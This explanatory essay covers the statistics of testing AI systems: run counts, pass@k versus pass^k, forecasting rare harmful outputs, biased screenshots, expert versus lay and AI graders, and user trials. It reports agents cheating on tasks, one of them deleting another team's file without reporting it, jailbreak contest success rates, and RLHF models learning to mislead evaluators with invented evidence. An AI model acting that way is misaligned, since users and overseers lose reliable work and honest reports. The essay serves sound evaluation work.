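Testers also miss some failures. If the manager spots only half of the chatbot's wrong answers, 20 answers that look right are compatible with an error rate of 28%. Professional evaluators have this problem too. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI used a language model to search the logs of agents' work for cheating. It tested this monitor on cases that people had identified by hand, but still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

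### Telling two models apart

Cheating by agents, for example, is rare in some models and common in others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

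Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives cheating rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Suppose somebody tries each model on 20 independent runs from the same mix of scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra would show no cheating 85% of the time (0.992^20), and Claude Fable 5.2 would show none 43% of the time (0.959^20). Astra would cheat less than Fable in only about half of such comparisons. In most of the rest the two would tie, and in about 7% Fable would cheat less. Informal testing is good enough to find a fault as common as Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, which even five runs would reveal more than 99% of the time.

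The number of runs needed to separate two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² for each model

The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The test should report a difference only 5% of the time if the models cheat equally often (the 5% level), and it should detect a difference of this size 80% of the time if there is one (80% power). For rates of 0.8% and 4.1%, the formula gives about 340 runs per model, in which the tester would expect about 3 cases of cheating from Astra and 14 from Fable. A stricter version, meant for small counts like these, gives about 400.

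The number of runs needed grows quickly as the rates get closer. GPT-6.2 Sol, another OpenAI model, cheated in 1.1% of runs. Distinguishing that rate from 0.8% would take about 16,000 independent runs of each model, so a reader shouldn't put much weight on which of the two ranks higher.

These calculations treat every run as independent. But Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent that cheats once on a task will probably cheat on it again. If the correlation between repeats were 0.5, the tester would need about 1,000 runs of each model instead of 340. In the extreme case, an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average cheating rate of 4%, and a tester who didn't try that scenario would never see it cheat.

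The rates also come from scenarios that Gray Swan built to test for cheating. An agent that files invoices may have far fewer opportunities to cheat, or different ones, so the 4.1% rate doesn't measure how often Claude Fable 5.2 will cheat on a company's everyday jobs.

An informal tester comparing two models learns more from a few trials if she gives both models the same tasks. She can ignore tasks on which both succeed or both fail, because they don't show which model is better. If the models were equally good and their results differed on six tasks, the chance that one model would win all six is only 3%. With five such tasks, the chance is 6%.

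### Running the same prompt again

Repeated runs of one prompt answer a narrower question, which is how far a user can rely on an answer she has already seen. There are two common ways to score k runs. One, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one run succeeds. The other, pass^k, requires every run to succeed. For a task with success rate p on each run, the chances are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With five runs, they move far apart:

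| Success rate per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% |

A user can't tell which row she is in from one good answer, or from an average success rate of 90% over many tasks. With that average, the system would solve about 59% of tasks five times out of five if it had the same chance of failing on every task, but 90% if it always failed on the same tenth of them.

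Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k in real agents. They tested the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. The results still varied, which they attributed to factors such as rounding in the hardware and the number of other requests a server is handling. An ordinary user can't control either of these, so she may get different results from identical prompts.

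Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The computing resources they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Users also could not rely on the agents to flag their own failures. When Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent afterwards how confident it was, most models' answers on τ-bench distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

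With only five runs per task, an agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed in all five runs in 59% of tests and get a perfect consistency score. The measure therefore tends to make agents look more consistent than they are, which strengthens the finding that consistency was low. It is less certain how far the finding extends to other work, because the study used only two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each.

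Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't show how results vary with wording. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rephrase each task in five ways. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. They suggest that a slight misreading does little damage in an airline's booking system because it allows only a few valid actions. On the open web, they think, the same misreading can start an agent on a different search.

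In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same group urged the US standards agency NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations. The agency's draft had treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group is right that a single run can't show whether failures are consistent or random. But someone limited to 100 runs can estimate the average success rate better with 100 different tasks than with 20 tasks run five times each, because results usually vary more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. The lawyers' plan, which tests every contract once and repeats some of them, is a sensible compromise.

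### Faults that appear only at scale

A fault that testers are unlikely to see can still affect many people. Suppose 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week with a chatbot. A fault that occurs in one conversation per million would then occur about 1,200 times a week. A developer who tested 1,000 conversations before release would have a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need to test about three million for a 95% chance.

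In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to avoid such huge tests. They used the fact that a prompt that gets a harmless answer on one try may get a harmful one on the hundredth. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This measures how close the prompt came to producing the behaviour, which a single answer can't show.

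Their method first estimates this probability for every prompt in a test set. It then uses the ten highest values to estimate how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. That gives a chance of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods.

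Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 prompts meant to get instructions out of a model, made forecasts from a small part of the set, and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest single prompt were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

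In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one prompt would produce the harmful information in more than half of its answers.

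The forecasts depend on ten prompts, so a different test set can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that later prompts would be the same kind as those in the test, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a product. The Claude models in the study are now several generations old, and the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

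Even so, the method is much better than reporting that 900 prompts produced no failure. The study also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. An informal tester can use part of this method. When a prompt gets a nearly bad answer, she may learn more from running it another 50 times than from trying 50 unrelated prompts.

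### Why shared screenshots mislead

Most people see more AI tests in other people's screenshots than they run themselves. Suppose 100,000 people each ask a new chatbot 20 questions, and one answer in 10,000 is absurd. Together they get about 200 absurd answers. If half of those end up online, anyone following the launch can find 100 different examples, although 99.8% of users never got one. The same happens with brilliant answers.

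Comparisons of models have the same problem. Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of tasks, and many people try both on 20 tasks. About one person in six will see a gap of four or more tasks by luck alone, and those people will split evenly over which model is clearly better. They are probably more likely to post their results than someone who saw both models succeed on 16 tasks.

A public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026 shows how much the number of attempts matters. Participants tried to get AI models past their safeguards and succeeded 157,308 times in 5.7 million messages, a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Someone who saw only screenshots of the successes would probably think the safeguards had failed completely.

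Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Some participants may have given up after a few messages, but skill and persistence probably also explain part of the difference. The 2.8% rate therefore doesn't predict how a beginner will do in an evening or an expert in a week.

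More examples don't show how often a behaviour occurs if nobody knows how many conversations they came from. Oracore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that users shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and the number grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour. The cases are evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories. But 698 out of 180,000 isn't a failure rate, because people chose which transcripts to share. The growth could also partly come from heavier use of agents, which have more opportunities to misbehave than chatbots do.

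People who share examples can make them more informative by deciding in advance which ones to show. *appendices supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking*, a supplement to a study of models that cheat, prints each model's first response to the first scenario in a randomly chosen set. The researchers therefore didn't pick the most striking responses, but a reader still can't calculate a rate from one response per model.

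Anyone who doubts a screenshot can run the prompt again, ideally ten times in new conversations with the same model and settings. If the fault appears in three of the ten runs, it is common on that prompt. If it never appears, the screenshot may still be genuine, because ten runs without the fault are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

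## Which tasks need an expert to judge the answers

Someone who runs a prompt ten times and counts the failures has to be able to recognise a failure. The clinic manager could recognise wrong answers about cancellation rules, because she had the policy sheet, but not wrong answers about blood tests. What a rater needs to know depends mainly on how people can tell that an answer is bad.

| How people can find out | Examples | Who can rate it | What helps | What an unqualified rater gets wrong |
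|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run it or try it | A web page, a spreadsheet formula | Anyone who knows what it should do | A list of awkward inputs | Judges by appearance, or tries only easy inputs |
| Compare it with what specialists know | A drug dose, a notice period, a chemistry problem | A specialist, or anyone with a good answer key | An answer key written by specialists | Takes a fluent answer for a correct one |
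| Ask the user if she likes it | The tone of a speech, ideas for dinner | The user | Hidden model names | Rates by his own preferences, not hers |
| Apply trained taste | A short story, a logo | Experienced writers or designers | Blind comparisons, several raters | Rewards smoothness and overlooks clichés |
| Wait for the results | Career advice, code that others will maintain | An experienced practitioner now, the results later | Follow-up, or a trial change to the code | Takes a good first impression for lasting quality |
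| Divide the checking, because nobody can do it all | A proof of millions of lines, a report with 900 citations | A computer for the steps, a specialist for what they are meant to show | A proof checker, a random sample | Checks the readable part and trusts the rest |

Many jobs have some parts that need an expert to judge and others that don't. When an AI assistant reviews a contract, a trainee can search the file to check that the quoted clauses exist, but only a lawyer can say whether a departure from the company's playbook is serious.

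### Code and other output that people can run

People often misjudge code that they only read. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where two unnamed models each write a program that a visitor requests. The site runs both programs, and the visitor tries them and votes. When one visitor asked for a gallery website, both models' code looked reasonable when read, but only one produced a working, attractive grid of images.

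Over five months the site gathered more than 14,000 conversations. The researchers ranked the models using only the 4,731 votes from longer conversations in which the code had run. They also asked AI models to judge the same pairs of programs. Most of these AI judges matched the visitors' votes better when given the results of running the code, such as screenshots. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 expert volunteers, so the visitors did not represent the general public, and their votes are weak evidence of how well people who have never programmed can judge code.

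Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs someone tries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines how this limitation affects training on human feedback. In this common method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly.

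The researchers asked ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge programs a model wrote before and after such training. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after the training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. They approved 47.9% of the wrong programs written after the training, up from 29.6% before.

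The students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't being lazy. But in a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, written without a time limit. In one example, a program produced after the training passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

The programming result was partly a product of how the model was trained. The researchers had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Their experiment with questions about long passages avoids this problem because the reward came from people's votes on chatbot answers. After that training, evaluators with three minutes per answer accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers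 and to invent more convincing evidence.

The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The problem remains wherever developers train on quick ratings, because a model can raise its score by improving only what raters check. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way.

Casual raters can best guard against missing errors by testing with a list of awkward inputs. For a spreadsheet that splits a restaurant bill, the list could include one diner, no diners, a refund and a total that doesn't divide evenly. A programmer can write the list in a few minutes, and anyone can then use it.

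### Medical, legal and scientific answers

Looking things up is a poor substitute for knowing a field. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions published in 2023, experts answered about 65% correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34% correctly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Someone who can't find the right answer with a search engine is unlikely to notice that a chatbot's answer is wrong. But anyone can mark such a test with the answer key, so experts are needed only to write the test and its key.

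Patients have no correct answers to check a medical reply against, and its accuracy has little effect on how much they trust it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave low-accuracy AI answers an average trust rating of 4.06, similar to the 3.85 they gave doctors' answers, and gave high-accuracy AI answers 4.26. Participants in *But it sounded confident* were very sceptical of a chatbot's inaccurate medical advice in some scenarios, but often agreed with it in others.

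*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared laypeople with physicians. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated three models' answers to 30 questions from a medical forum, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and the least likely to do harm. The laypeople gave all three similar ratings. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

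The sample was tiny, and the two groups answered different questions. Physicians rated the answers' accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, clear and usable they were. Laypeople weren't asked to rate accuracy, so the study can't show how well they judge it. It does show that laypeople can be equally satisfied with chatbot answers that physicians rate quite differently.

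Picking the better of two answers can take less expertise than finding the errors in them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time. But the beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and they often disagreed about which answers contained them. The beginner could choose between the two sources as well as the expert, but would have been a poor judge of whether a particular answer was safe to follow.

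Laypeople also have difficulty judging legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of the advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on lawyers' advice. Willingness to act measures how persuasive advice is, not whether it is correct, and the study did not hold the length and complexity of the advice constant.

A layperson may also leave out facts that a legal question depends on. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about real civil cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. Their messages were of similar length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key details and the others 68.1%. If a tester leaves out a crucial fact, a chatbot can give an answer that is correct for the facts it received but wrong for the actual case, and the tester will not notice.

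The clinic manager can solve much of this problem by asking a clinician to list what a good answer to each test question must and must not include. For a question about a fasting blood test, the list might require how many hours to fast and a warning not to stop prescribed medicines without asking. A receptionist can then check answers against the list and send the clinician any that include medical advice it doesn't cover.

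### AI models as graders

Because experts are expensive, researchers often use another AI model to grade answers. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), agreement between medical experts and an AI grader reached a kappa of 0.649, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts looked for clinically important errors, while AI graders relied more on how closely an answer's wording matched the reference answer.

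AI graders have shown a similar weakness in law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The AI grader's marks for style and language were close to the human examiners' marks, but its marks for legal substance were very different, and it overlooked many of the weak points the examiners identified. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025) compared two models' legal answers. Professionals rated OpenAI's 4.1 mini clearly higher than Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on accuracy, completeness and clarity, but an AI grader found no meaningful difference.

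Some ways of reporting agreement make AI graders look better than they are. *HealMed* (2026) compared an AI grader's scores with medical experts' on a five-point scale, using 45 answers in each of three languages. In Japanese, 64.4% of the AI scores were within one point of the expert's, but the concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.11. If both graders give nearly every answer a 3 or a 4, their scores will nearly always be within one point of each other, even if they disagree about which answers are better. The coefficient was 0.56 in Chinese and 0.77 in Thai, so a grader that works in one language may fail in another.

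AI graders can do well on narrower tasks. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the strongest AI graders came close to the level of agreement individual physicians reached. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing an AI grader with physicians separately on each criterion. This is sensible because a grader that is good at spotting incomplete answers can still be bad at spotting dangerous ones.

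### Personal preference and trained taste

Only the user can judge whether she likes the tone of a reply, but her beliefs about who wrote it can affect her opinion. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, participants rated medical answers as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, whether or not that was true. A user who wants to know which of two chatbots she prefers should therefore ask a friend to hide the names.

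Literary writing is more complicated, because trained readers and the general public may want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American writing programmes and three AI models write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work.

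The AI models at first worked from instructions and a few examples. The trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for both quality and fidelity to the author's style. The general readers preferred the AI excerpts for quality and had no clear preference on style. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 for quality, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. They seem to have applied a shared standard that the general readers lacked.

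In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons readers gave in a closely related experiment. Lay judges wrote mostly about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised an excerpt for being easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

The experts' shared standard could be wrong, since they had been through similar programmes and were judging one another's work. But loyalty to their own group's style can't fully explain their judgments. Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors, training it further on each author's complete works. The trained readers then chose the AI excerpt for quality 58% of the time, and the general readers 70%. An automatic detector identified 97% of the earlier AI excerpts as machine-written,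 but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained readers had apparently been reacting to real features of the earlier AI texts, such as clichés, that the general readers didn't mind.

Who should rate a piece of writing depends on what it is for. A literary magazine should ask its editors, and a company that wants people to finish its newsletter should ask subscribers. A casual tester can say that she enjoyed a story, but to call it well written she has to apply a standard she may not have learned.

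### Advice and code that people have to live with

Some faults show up only after the rating. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the training also led the model to write incorrect programs that were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. A rater with ten minutes can ignore this and just run the program, which leaves the problem for the programmer who has to change it next year. Evaluators can find such problems sooner by asking a colleague to make a small change now and timing it.

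Advice is harder to rate because its quality doesn't fully determine the outcome. Suppose that 70% of people who follow sound career advice are satisfied a year later, compared with 50% of those who follow poor advice. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 90 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two failure rates. One satisfied user is therefore very weak evidence that the advice was sound.

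Before the results are known, an experienced practitioner can judge whether the advice fits the available facts, but predicting its effect is much harder. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of AI-written arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance, so a single expert's forecast of this kind deserves little weight.

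### Proofs that nobody can read

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

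Lean translates what the author wrote into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing its business. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

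They certified the statement separately because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal sentence, but not that the sentence means what people think it means. The Lean manual makes the same point about its checking tool. For example, the Riemann hypothesis says that every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. If someone defined the zeta function wrongly, so that it had no other zeros, the formal sentence would be trivially true. Every checker would accept a proof of it, but the real hypothesis would still be open.

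Human expertise was therefore most important for the formal statement of the hypothesis, which takes up one line, and for the definitions behind it. Mathlib already contained that line, so Alpöge had not written it himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project that produced the statement more than a year earlier, when there was no proof it could have been written to suit.

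Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions about any proof checked in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Software can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs somebody who knows the mathematics.

Faults in Lean are a concern. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Reviewers of the Riemann proof used several independent checkers, some written in different programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another. According to Mint, two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept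 an incorrect proof.

Experts can also use software to find the few lines worth reading. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Buzzard checked for cheating in an earlier, genuine proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 13 million lines. He asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it returned roughly 100 lines.

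A computer-checked proof is worth much less if no specialist has checked the formal statement it relies on. In a January 2026 discussion archived by the Lean community (2026), members considered a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One participant looked up the formal statement behind the proof, thought it was wrong, and asked whether any expert had checked it.

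Checking that a proof is correct also doesn't show whether it is illuminating. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the Riemann proof exceedingly likely to be correct but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Mathematicians will have to judge whether it contains ideas worth learning.

A proof checker can't verify most long outputs, but a rater can check a sample. In a report with 900 citations, for example, she can check 60 at random. If all 60 support the text, the share of bad citations is below about 5% by the 3/n rule. She should also check every citation that the main conclusion depends on, because one bad citation there can do more damage than twenty elsewhere.

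### When experts disagree

Pairs of professional graders agreed 71% of the time in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupations, some by AI models and some by people. If professionals couldn't agree, it might seem pointless to prefer their judgement to anyone else's.

That figure is compatible with fairly good graders. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each grader independently picks it with probability q. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

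q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives a q of about 82%. The majority of three such graders would be right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 92%. Adding two graders therefore cuts the error rate from 18% to 8%. The German study of clinical questions used this approach with several physicians and found that it settled most cases and made the results less dependent on any one of them.

More raters don't help if they all overlook the same thing. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested AI systems that answer questions about research in their fields. Only one checked the citations without first coming across a mistake. If that rate is typical, a panel of three experts has a 27% chance of including somebody who checks. A written rule to open every citation would solve the problem, and a research assistant could follow it.

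Written rules also make raters judge answers by the same standard. Without them, one doctor may count an outdated drug name as a factual error while another counts only mistakes that could harm a patient, so they may score the same answer differently even when they agree about the medicine. In *AI Consilium*, physicians score each part of an answer from 0 to 3 on the same eight criteria. But raters may miss a serious fault that the rules leave out, so they need a way to report one.

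Automatic checks work better than a single expert wherever a program can do the testing. The 34 tests per problem in the programming benchmark caught errors that trained students missed in ten minutes of checking, and no mathematician could check 17 million lines. But people have to decide what to test, and their mistakes there affect every result.

Some disagreements between experts shouldn't be averaged away. If one doctor would send a patient to hospital tonight and another would wait until morning, a middling score for a chatbot that recommends waiting hides the most useful information, which is that the doctors disagree. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that in subjective tasks, disagreement among experts is part of what researchers should study. The calculation for three graders doesn't apply in such cases, because it assumes that one answer is right.

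An expert's field also has to match the task closely. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they had disagreed with an AI grader about whether an answer was relevant. They deferred to the grader significantly more often on topics that were only close to their speciality than on topics within it.

Self-reported expertise isn't enough to qualify someone as a rater. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Online workers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students with training. The recruitment site may not have made clear that "expertise" meant linguistics. It is safer to choose raters by testing whether they can tell good answers from bad ones in a small set of known quality.

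Good expert ratings take a lot of time. OpenAI's professionals needed more than an hour per comparison on average, and the benchmark used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, which adds up to about 2,000 hours per model. OpenAI also built an AI grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them.

If an expert is available for only one afternoon, she should first write the answer key and the scoring rules. Two non-expert raters can then mark all the answers, and the expert can settle their disagreements. She should also check a few answers they agree on, in case both missed the same error.

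## Measuring what people achieve with an AI system

A clinician can confirm that a chatbot's reply about a fasting blood test is correct, but the patient may still eat breakfast before the test. She may not have told the chatbot which test she was having, or she may have skimmed its reply. Anyone testing a system that people will use therefore has to distinguish between how the model scores alone, what people achieve with it, and what they believe they achieved.

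Benchmarks measure how well the model performs on its own. What people achieve with the system matters more for most decisions, but it means little without a comparison. If 60% of patients prepare correctly after asking the chatbot and 65% do after reading the clinic's leaflet, the chatbot is no improvement on the leaflet. Informal tests usually record how much people believe the system helped. Someone who says a chatbot saved her an hour is comparing the time she spent with her guess at how long the job would have taken without it.

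### Medical advice that got lost on the way

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a trial that compared models alone with people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five next steps, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

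The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults to play the patients and randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Participants chose a next step and named the conditions that had led them to it. Each group gave 600 responses, with at most two from any one person.

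On average, models given the full text of a scenario named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose next steps about equally well, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

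Communication failed at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% of cases when they had the whole scenario, so users had often left out something the model needed. Users then dropped roughly half of the correct suggestions from their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were right, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

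Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those they added symptoms later. Two people with the headache scenario sent similar descriptions to GPT-4o, which advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which a doctor would have asked about. The models also made mistakes of their own. One recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

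Scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while its users scored below 20%. An exam question contains the relevant symptoms and a short list of possible answers, so it doesn't test whether a patient will mention the symptoms or recognise the right answer among several.

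Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to real users' results. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results showed no relation to real users' results on the same scenarios. Their choices of next step were only weakly related to real users' choices. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. With only ten scenarios per model, the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer couldn't safely have relied on the simulation instead of testing with people.

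People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they were no better at choosing next steps and worse at naming conditions. A satisfaction survey would therefore have favoured GPT-4o.

Participants in the trial read a description of a headache, and a frightened patient who actually had one might describe it better or worse. Models tested without users received a tidy summary that no real patient can supply, so part of their lead over users was unavoidable. This doesn't affect the comparison between users and the control group. But with 600 responses per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about eight percentage points or more in the choice of next step, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

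The three models are also more than two years old, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details. Medical trials tend to test older models. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, while the median preprint tested one released three months before.

### Developers who felt faster

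Professionals can also misjudge what AI does for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen programmers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

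The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

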